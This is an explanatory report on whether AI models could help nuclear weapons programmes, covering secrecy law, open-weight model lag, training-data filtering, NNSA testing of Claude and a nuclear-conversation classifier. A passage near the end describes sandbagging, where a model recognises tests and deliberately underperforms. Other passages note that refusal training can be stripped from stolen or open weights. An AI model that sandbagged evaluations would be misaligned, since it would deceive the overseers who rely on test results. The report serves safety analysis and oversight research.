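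They distinguish models that a company runs on its own servers from open-weight models. A company can filter the outputs of a model on its own servers, so perhaps only those outputs would be Restricted Data. An open-weight model has no reliable filter, and nobody can recall it once its developer has released it. If someone can retrieve the information from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then the weights, or the part of them that carries the information, might be secret from the moment of training.

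The Act's penalties apply to a person who intends to injure the United States, or who has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it. Anthropic and others have warned publicly that future models might pose nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use such warnings to show that a developer had this "reason to believe". That would be awkward, because the companies that look hardest for the danger would be the most exposed to the penalties.

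All of this is one reading of the law. The Progressive ruling does not bind other courts, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model or its output. It is also unclear who "communicates" when a model gives a user an answer that no employee of the company has seen.

The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" weapon design and doesn't mention accuracy. Read literally, it could include a confident but wrong answer, just as it included the Livermore design before anyone had established that the bomb would work. Legal secrecy is therefore a poor guide to uplift, because the definition might cover a useless answer but not useful advice on guarding or stealing material. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool, and whether governments should concentrate on later steps instead.

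### How accurate are the answers?

A model that combines public papers incorrectly may lead its user to try an approach that fails, rather than help them avoid it. The public evidence on this is poor. In an informal test in 2025, Wellerstein asked chatbots for diagrams of nuclear weapons, and they drew garbled ones.

That should give little comfort, because drawing a labelled picture and explaining a subject in words are different abilities, and the first still lags behind. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (August 2026) discusses a wrongly labelled map that someone made with OpenAI's tools for a presentation, and observes that current systems produce impressive text and pictures but still go badly wrong when they label the pictures. A garbled diagram is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system could explain the subject in writing, and a trial from 2025 is even weaker evidence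 about the text models of late 2026.

Better evidence would come from experts grading written answers on weapon physics without knowing who or what produced them. The experts in the study by Gupta and colleagues graded only a smuggling scenario. Outsiders can't easily run such a test, because the people best qualified to grade the answers hold security clearances, and the law limits what they can say about weapon design.

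A trained weapons physicist would catch many of a model's errors but needs the model least. A novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right. Even the three Livermore physicists learned how good their design was only when people with secret computer codes checked it. A model might help catch some errors, for example by checking its own calculations or pointing out contradictions between sources. It is not publicly known whether that would be enough for weapon design.

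### Models inside the weapons laboratories

Some models now run alongside secret data. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos shares the machine with Livermore and Sandia, the other two NNSA laboratories. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists work at the three sites. When OpenAI first announced the partnership, Gizmodo's *OpenAI is getting into the nuclear weapons game* listed planned uses such as treating disease and detecting biological and cyber threats. The laboratory's later announcement also mentions studying how plutonium ages.

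The announcement does not say that anyone trained the model on weapons data. A scientist can give a model a secret document to read during a conversation without changing its weights. The secret is then in the document and any record of the conversation. If the laboratory instead trains the model further on secret documents, some of their content may end up in the weights, and anyone who copies the weights may copy the secrets too.

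The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, makes this difference more important because one of its aims is to train scientific models on the government's own research data. If any of those data concern weapons, the resulting models would themselves be secret.

In such a setting, teaching the model to refuse serves little purpose. The users are weapons scientists with clearances, and a model that declined to discuss plutonium would be no use to them. The system around the model has to provide the protection by controlling who can log in, which documents each person's copy can read, and where the records go, and by making the weights hard to carry out of the building.

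One of these problems is new. A post at Canisius University points out that language models can infer facts from several documents together, including facts that no human had noticed. Governments protect secrets by giving each document a classification level and each person a clearance. But a model that reads two secret documents may produce a conclusion that belongs at a higher level than either, and show it to someone cleared only for the originals. Preventing this would require checking the model's answers as well as each document's label.

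None of this puts secrets into public chatbots, as long as the classified copies and their records stay where they are. But anyone who stole a model trained on weapons data could run it without the company's classifiers, so the safeguards on the public version would make no difference.

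## Does the help depend on access to a frontier model?

It depends on the kind of help. If a model mostly finds and explains public facts, an older or freely available model can do the same, and safeguards on the newest models change little. If the help requires long expert reasoning, it probably appears first in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reaches freely available ones some months later. No published measurement shows which case is closer to the truth for nuclear weapons.

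### Four kinds of access

Most people use a public model that runs on its developer's servers. All the layers of a safeguard can work there, because every message passes through those servers.

Some customers, such as government testers, get a version with fewer restrictions after the developer has checked who they are and what they want it for. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured the abilities of American models with their safeguards switched off. Most of the protection in such a release comes from the identity check, so anyone who steals a trusted customer's login gets past most of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that the developer instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when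 working for a trusted user.

A closed model's classifiers and account reviews run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The thief also gets a frontier model without waiting for anyone to release an equivalent.

Anyone can lawfully obtain an open-weight model's weights, which gives them the same technical control over the model as someone who had stolen them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that training such a model to refuse still has some effect, but that people who hold the weights can often undo it easily.

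| Layer | Public model | Trusted-user release | Stolen weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Works | Works, unless the developer restores the knowledge | Works in part | Works in part |
| Refusal training | Works | Often relaxed | Removable | Removable |
| Classifiers | Work | Relaxed or switched off | Gone | Gone from private copies |
| Account review | Works | Works | Gone | Gone from private copies |
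| Control over who gets the model | Weak | Strong | Gone | Gone |

A company that releases an open-weight model may also run it as a chatbot with its own classifiers, but those classifiers affect only the people who use the company's version.

### Retrieval or reasoning?

One view is that a model helps because it finds the right documents and explains them clearly. The concerns of the Frontier Model Forum's experts partly support this view for attacks on nuclear sites, because the help they feared, including help with deceiving staff, depends on gathering and combining information. Many existing models can already do some of that.

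O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that has to look something up probably offers limited uplift, because its user could have run the same search. That is right for a single fact, but less so when the model has to search a thousand long documents. So if the retrieval view is correct, models could still do harm, but a safeguard on one company's newest model can't do much about it, because so many other models offer the same service.

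On the reasoning view, the valuable help is hours or days of expert work, such as setting up a simulation, noticing that its results make no sense and finding out why. Allison and Herzog argue that computers can increasingly take over calculations that once needed large teams or full-scale tests, and that much of the software is open source or sold commercially. A novice lacks the skill to use it. If models can supply that skill, the best ones will probably be the first to do so, and safeguards on them would for a while keep it from people who have no other source.

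This advantage lasts only until open-weight models are good enough for the same task. Allison and Herzog think that could happen for weapon design and secret enrichment within a few years, but they have no measurements to back it.

Researchers could test the two views by giving the same nuclear tasks to similar groups of people. One group would have only a search engine, and each of the others would also have one model: a two-year-old model, a current open-weight model, or a current frontier model with its safeguards off. If all the models helped about equally, that would support the retrieval view, whereas if only the frontier model helped, that would support the reasoning view. Another group could receive the relevant documents in advance but no model. If that group did as well as the groups with models, the models helped mostly by finding the documents.

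Nobody has published a comparison of how much weaker and stronger models help with nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues tested one model against a search engine in one smuggling scenario, which cannot show how the help changes as models improve.

Results from other fields suggest the answer matters because an open-weight model can come close to frontier models on some tasks but fall well behind on others. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, against three leading American models. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91% right and the American models got between 91% and 96%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the American models between 61% and 80%. On building working attacks from software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the American models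 between 38% and 57%.

So an open-weight model may be nearly as good as frontier models at answering hard questions and still be far behind on long projects. These figures are only a rough guide to the nuclear case, because the science questions require reasoning as well as recall, and scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to score much higher. But if a weapons programme mostly needs answers, GLM-5.2 may already provide most of the help a frontier model would, though the difference could be large if the programme needs sustained technical work.

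### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared models using a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model then available and calculated how long leading models had been scoring clearly higher.

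The test was lenient toward open-weight models, which only had to score higher in 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI also says the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and leading closed companies don't always release their best models. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its evidence is imperfect, though, partly because outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests may run them badly, making them look worse than they are.

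For cyber tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end came from short tasks that test a single skill, and the high end from simulated attacks on a company network. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't show whether later open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

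Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) lists the newest estimate, a gap of six to seven months for cyber. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

None of these figures measures the lag in nuclear help, and AISI states that readers cannot infer anything about other abilities from its cyber results. The nuclear lag could be zero if the help is mostly retrieval, or much longer than seven months if it depends on long technical work, where open-weight models do worst. Four months is only a convenient example.

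### What four months is worth

Suppose a developer releases a closed model that can speed up a nuclear programme, and its safeguard is perfect. Four months later, someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability and no working safeguard. A government has just begun a programme that would take five years unaided, and either model would let its staff work a quarter faster throughout.

- Without any model, the programme takes 60 months.
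- With the model from the first day, it takes 60 / 1.25 = 48 months.
- With the model from month four, it takes 4 + 56 / 1.25 = 48.8 months.

The model saves the government a year. The perfect safeguard takes back 0.8 of a month, or a little over three weeks.

The safeguard cancels 4/60, or about 7%, of the time the model would save, however much the model speeds up the work. (For a lag of L months, a programme of T months and a speed-up of s, the safeguard delays the programme by L × (1 − 1/s) months, and the model would otherwise save T × (1 − 1/s) months, so the share cancelled is L/T.) A lag of eight months would cancel 13%, and a lag of two years 40%. Even a government that could do nothing without the model would lose only four months, because it could wait for the open-weight model and then carry out the same plan. A government that needed the model only in the third year of its programme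 would lose nothing.

Three extra weeks could still matter if inspectors found the programme in that time. But if the chance of discovery is 10% a year, those weeks raise it by less than one percentage point.

The result is very different for a group that has stolen fissile material and needs help with design. Suppose the police have a 20% chance of finding the group each month. If it had to wait four months for the open-weight model, it would have about a 59% chance of being caught first (1 − 0.8⁴). The safeguard may prevent a catastrophe in this case, but only if the theft happens during the few months when closed models can give the help and open-weight models cannot, because a group that steals material after that can download an open-weight model.

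Closed models keep improving, so open-weight models may always lack some new ability. The government gets each improvement about four months late, but these delays don't accumulate, so it finishes at most four months late.

Defenders can also use the lag to prepare, as AISI says of cyber ability. A software company can often fix a flaw and release the update within weeks, but nuclear defences change more slowly. Allison and Herzog observe that promising detection software may sit unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrecy, long validation procedures or bureaucracy. Four months of warning therefore helps a nuclear inspector less than it helps a software company, unless the inspector already has a plan.

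The example assumes that the open-weight model is as helpful as the closed one and that nothing in the model itself limits its help. The next question is whether developers and governments have checked these assumptions.

### What developers and governments have tested

Public tests of recent open-weight models mostly cover dangers other than nuclear weapons. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers the model's general abilities, cyber skills, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, but it contains no nuclear test. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

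The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only cyber abilities. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

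Developers' own reports show a similar pattern. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an American open-weight model, has sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but none on nuclear weapons. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those rates are for the model as released and don't predict how an altered copy would behave.

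Developers have sensible reasons for leaving nuclear weapons out of their tests. Fissile material is hard to obtain, which makes nuclear weapons seem less urgent than biological ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies without access to restricted information find it hard to design a realistic test or decide what result would be alarming. Governments may also have run nuclear tests on models and kept the results secret. But a developer that has not tested its open-weight model for nuclear uplift cannot claim to have found none, and the public cannot tell whether that model has already made another company's safeguard irrelevant.

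### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is the safeguard most likely to survive the release of a model's weights. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier companies already do some basic filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, none of the companies that mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

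*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts that could bear on biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In one version they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. They then tested the models on a public set of biology questions, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

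The filtered models did much worse on those questions and about as well on everything else. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a real improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good text to train on would be harder. The collection and test questions they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, which might stop a small group but not a government.

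The other weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer with the question, the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of the dangerous subject reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack.

For nuclear weapons, filtering training data would limit a model's ability to retrieve information more than its ability to reason. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Skill in mathematics, physics and programming comes from so many documents that a developer could not remove it without ruining the model. Filtering out facts that anyone can look up also achieves little, because those facts were of little value to begin with. The benefit is probably greatest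 for facts that are public but hard to find.

It is also harder to decide which nuclear texts to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This is fairly easy because genomes are labeled. Nuclear texts don't come with labels like that, and the Frontier Model Forum says it is difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the general problem that a developer has to either leave in some dangerous text or remove useful text.

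That study offers a partial way around the problem. Its method steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a particular set of the model's parameters during training, and the developer can later erase them. When the researchers used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model lost less of its other knowledge than it would have with filtering. The method also coped better with mislabelled documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions that a related technique has the further advantage of producing one model with the dangerous ability for trusted users and another without it for everyone else.

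Another approach is to filter a subject out of the training data and also actively suppress it during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER* with medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model. Retraining that model to the level of an unfiltered one took over twenty times as much medical text as it would have after filtering alone.

All these models are small. Beam has about seventy times as many parameters as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and a more capable model may be better at working out what its developer left out. But in tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger ones. It is unknown whether that continues at Beam's size, or holds for nuclear engineering at all.

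## How can nuclear capability be tested when the answers are classified?

The main way is to have the government do the testing. The people who know which answers would really help a weapons programme hold security clearances and aren't allowed to explain the subject to an AI company. Since 2024, Anthropic has therefore let the NNSA question its models and has received only a general account of the results. This allows testing without revealing secrets to the company, but outsiders can't check what the NNSA found. It also depends on good relations between the company and the government, which broke down in 2026.

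### Why even a grade can be secret

A developer ordinarily tests a model by checking its answers against an answer key. The score shows how capable the model is, and the individual answers show what to change. For nuclear weapon design, the developer has no reliable key. It could hire a physicist to write one from public sources, but most physicists wouldn't know where those sources are wrong, and any who did couldn't say because the information is classified.

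Government experts know the correct answers, but they would reveal them by grading a model's responses. If a model offers three explanations of some effect and an expert marks one as correct, anyone who sees the mark learns a secret without seeing a classified document. The organisers of the Nth Country Experiment worried that a raised eyebrow could reveal information in the same way.

A total score reveals much less than a mark for each answer. Suppose the experts mark 20 answers and report only that 14 were right. Those 14 could be any of 38,760 combinations, so the developer can't tell which answers were right and doesn't know which ones to worry about. Repeated totals can reveal more. If the developer changed one answer, sent the set back and saw the total fall to 13, it would know that the original answer was right. The government therefore has reason to report rarely and vaguely, which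 makes its reports less useful for fixing the model.

The model's answers also need protection, since they might count as Restricted Data. The simplest approach is to bring the model into a secure government system and keep the questions, answers and scores there.

### The arrangement with the NNSA

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, but in its account of the work it gives April as the start. The agreement may have preceded the testing.

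The first step was to install the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before.

NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* quotes Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, as telling WIRED that the NNSA had since tested successive Claude models in its secure cloud and sent the company feedback.

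After about a year, the two sides also began working on countermeasures. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs it could legally share, and Anthropic used the list to build its classifier for nuclear conversations.

The public doesn't know what the NNSA asked, how many people took part or which kinds of actor they imitated. It also doesn't know whether anyone compared what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without it. Without that comparison, even experts with access to all the classified information could not measure uplift.

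It is also unclear whether the NNSA tested Claude with its safeguards on or off. Axios describes the aim as making sure Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the released model. But Wendin Smith, the NNSA official then responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke to Axios about testing AI's ability to generate risky outputs. A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get that day, while a test with them off shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or getting past the refusals. For its biological tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

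### What Anthropic's system cards reveal

Anthropic publishes a long report called a system card with each major model. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published in May, has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic says there that it runs no tests of its own in this area, relies on the NNSA, and does "not publish the results of these evaluations". Anthropic itself doesn't learn much more, because the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with it.

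Anthropic's November 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 has almost exactly the same paragraph, as does its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The models improved considerably over those nine months, but readers of the cards could not tell whether the NNSA's opinion of them had changed.

These cards also contain a judgement about nuclear weapons without any published nuclear evidence. At the time, Anthropic used the same thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher one, called CBRN-4, was the ability to give substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme. Such a programme is similar to that of the state with a weak technical base, for which missing knowledge probably matters most. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of CBRN-4, but all the detailed results in the card concern biology. The NNSA's findings may well have supported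 the judgement, but readers cannot check this.

Later in 2026, Anthropic dropped the nuclear paragraph from its cards. The table of contents of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview has headings for chemical and biological risks, but none for nuclear risk. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Its weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The October edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises tests of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and its risk conclusions cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and autonomy.

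Two events in February might explain the change. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these thresholds, and the US government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. The rewrite is the more likely explanation, because the April card has a heading about the move to the new policy and the new thresholds are named only for chemical and biological weapons. Even if the rewrite is why the section disappeared, that wouldn't show whether the testing continued.

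### What a company can do alone

A developer without government help can still test a model with unclassified questions. OpenAI tested o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024, with multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and on expert knowledge of radiological and nuclear weapons, all based on public information. It concluded from these tests that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop such a weapon. It acknowledged that its assessment of particular steps was limited because it used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's involvement. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks for each model to a list of subjects for further research.

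Multiple-choice questions are mainly useful while models do badly on them. A model that fails a nuclear engineering exam probably can't guide a novice through a weapons programme, but passing doesn't show that it can, because answering exam questions is different from helping someone carry out a project. By February 2026, Anthropic's automated biology tests for the higher threshold were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. Nuclear exams from 2024 would probably have the same problem now.

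A company can also watch people use the model. Gupta and colleagues did this at Amazon with their smuggling scenario, which needed no classified answer key because it was about moving material rather than designing a weapon. Other unclassified tasks could cover more of a weapons programme. For example, a developer could measure whether a model helps novices find a fault in a simulated chemical plant or manage a delayed construction project. Such work is much of the effort in producing fissile material, and the results don't need to be classified.

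Anthropic may be moving towards doing more of this work itself. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was recruiting analysts on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts could help it write better unclassified tests and understand the NNSA's guidance. But a former weapons scientist who joins Anthropic can't share classified information with the company, so it still wouldn't have the classified answers.

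### What a null result can mean

A null result means that the testers found no dangerous ability. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have failed to bring it out, or the model may have held back.

How reassuring the result is depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if it existed. Suppose, in an invented example, that experts think there is a 30% chance that a model could give serious help, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would find the ability 60% of the time, the chance that the model has it after a null result is:

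(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

A better test, which would find the ability 90% of the time, lowers the chance to about 4%. A weak test, which would find it only 20% of the time, leaves the chance at about 26%, hardly lower than before.

Weapons scientists may underestimate a model because they have little practice in getting good work out of one. They may also dismiss an answer describing a weapon that is poor by modern standards but good enough for a terrorist group. Results depend on the model's tools and instructions too. In its biological tests, Anthropic gives models search and other software, studies their failures and rewrites its instructions in response. If the NNSA's copy of Claude couldn't search the open web, the test would have underestimated what an ordinary user could get, especially if most of a model's nuclear help comes from finding and combining public documents.

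A model may openly refuse to answer, which testers will notice, or quietly give a worse answer than it could, which AI researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag only in tests, a model would have to recognise them, and some models can. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't say so. A long series of expert questions about weapons would be fairly easy to recognise as a test.

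A model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming on it. Anthropic found no instances of this sandbagging when it monitored the use of Claude Opus 5 inside the company. This is mildly reassuring, but the monitoring covered everyday work rather than questions about nuclear weapons, and monitors could miss a weak answer that looks like an honest mistake.

The NNSA could estimate how reliably its test detects dangerous nuclear capability by running it on a model known to have that capability, such as one given access to secret documents. If the testers failed to get dangerous help from that model, their failure to get it from Claude would be little evidence that Claude can't provide it. This check would be possible only inside a classified system, and there is no public sign that anyone has done it.

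The public doesn't even know whether the NNSA's results for Claude were null. Anthropic released the models, which suggests that the NNSA found nothing it thought should stop a release. But Anthropic and the NNSA later built a detector for nuclear conversations, perhaps because the tests found something worrying or because they expected later models to be more capable.

### Why biology has better evidence

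Anthropic has published much more about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. For Claude Opus 4, it asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without a model scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

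Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit and released the model with stronger safeguards.

Outside critics can also see when Anthropic relaxes a limit. In another trial, scientists with doctorates wrote a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the errors serious enough to ruin it, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8, not far above that. In the next system card, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit to 1.8, so a model would have to help much more to trigger the warning. Anthropic said the new limit better reflected the obstacles in a real laboratory. The change didn't affect the outcome,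 because the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, but critics can at least argue about it, which they can't do with a nuclear limit.

These trials tested only written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned them to work with language models or with only the internet, on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. About 5% of those with the models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial found no overall benefit from the models of mid-2025, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

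A nuclear version of that experiment would be much harder to run. Biologists can practise on harmless organisms, which behave much like dangerous ones and grow in ordinary laboratories. Turning fissile material into a weapon has no equally good stand-in. A researcher also cannot ask 153 members of the public to design a weapon on paper, because any good design and the experts' comments on it would be secret by law.

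The nearest precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, whose physicists had clearances but no secret information. The government could repeat it with two groups of newly cleared physicists, one with a model and the other with only the internet, and have weapons designers grade the results. This would directly measure uplift at the design stage, but it would be expensive, the groups would probably be small, and the results would almost certainly stay secret. Physicists with doctorates would be poor stand-ins for a lone novice, although they might resemble the staff of a small state programme.

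Biological testing is not fully open either. CAISI tested Opus 4.6 on biology for a week with other parts of the government, and Anthropic's card describes the test but gives no result. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says it has a limited understanding of state biological weapons programmes, partly because of "information access restrictions". The company could measure how much its model helped people in a trial, but it was much less sure how much help would matter to a real programme.

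### When the company and the government fall out

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that, according to Axios, called on the Department of Energy and other agencies to test the safety of AI models in classified settings. The NNSA was already doing this kind of testing. Axios doubted whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA did, at least through 2025, when the two announced their classifier.

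The trouble came from a separate dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using the company's products (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could keep military contractors from working with it.

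The order was about using Claude, while the NNSA was checking it for dangers. NNSA staff can't test Claude without running it, so read strictly, the order would have ended the tests too. When Salem (2026) asked the agency about this for *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, a spokesperson replied that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", which left open whether the testing would continue.

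Relations later improved for a while after the Pentagon dispute, a thaw that Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) credits the White House with leading. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official told the Associated Press that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test secure government computer systems, and that its Mythos model had found weaknesses within hours. So by June the order had not ended all classified work with the company. But this work tested the government's computers, and it doesn't show that the NNSA was still testing Claude's nuclear knowledge.

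In the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but disputed that the government's security concern justified the order.

As of October 2026, it is not publicly clear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. This uncertainty matters more for nuclear weapons than for biological ones because Anthropic has its own biological tests but said in February 2026 that it had no nuclear ones. If the NNSA has stopped, a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons may have ended the only expert testing of whether new Claude models can help someone build a nuclear weapon.

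A more general arrangement may eventually replace deals between one company and one agency. In June, the Associated Press reported on a new executive order that sets up a framework under which the government can spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. A month might be enough for cleared experts to question a model thoroughly, but participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline.

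## How does the NNSA and Anthropic classifier work, and what did its tests show?

The classifier labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, using warning signs that NNSA experts chose. In the only test with published figures, it caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. That is a good result for a first version. But the test used only a few hundred invented prompts, so it gives little idea of how many real attempts the classifier would catch, or how many innocent people it would flag.

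### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The warning signs on the NNSA's list, which Anthropic calls nuclear risk indicators, help to separate conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers can work with it but the public can't see it. If the most telling sign of a weapons programme is classified, the NNSA had to leave it out or describe it more vaguely to keep the list unclassified.

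Anthropic hasn't explained how it turned the list into a classifier, but it mentions "classifier scores", and most classifiers give each item a score and flag everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more innocent ones. Suppose a student's question about metals scores 60 and a smuggler's scores 70. A cut-off of 65 would flag only the smuggler. If the scores were reversed, any cut-off low enough to flag the smuggler would also flag the student.

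The published results therefore describe the classifier at one setting. Anthropic has chosen a cautious setting for its cyber attack classifiers, and accepts in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that they will block some harmless work. The nuclear classifier seems to be set less cautiously, since it missed some concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones, although the benign prompts may have been easy to classify.

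To test the classifier, Anthropic needed examples with known answers. It didn't want to show users' conversations to a government agency, and the NNSA couldn't share classified material. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels. The company then revised the classifier in response to the agency's comments and repeated the process.

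Repeating the cycle improves a classifier but can inflate its score. Once engineers have adjusted it to get a particular prompt right, its success on that prompt no longer predicts how it will do on a new one. Engineers usually avoid this by setting aside some prompts only for the final test. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did this. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the same material to "train and test" the classifier, which would make the problem worse. But Axios appears to confuse the list of indicators with the synthetic prompts, so its report is weak evidence.

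### Does it block or only flag?

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it apparently only flagged conversations, although some press accounts said it blocked them. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it could block concerning conversations. The article's example was building nuclear reactors, but Anthropic counts nuclear energy as a benign subject. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool to flag potential nuclear weapons misuse* (2025) refers to flagging in the headline and blocking in the text.

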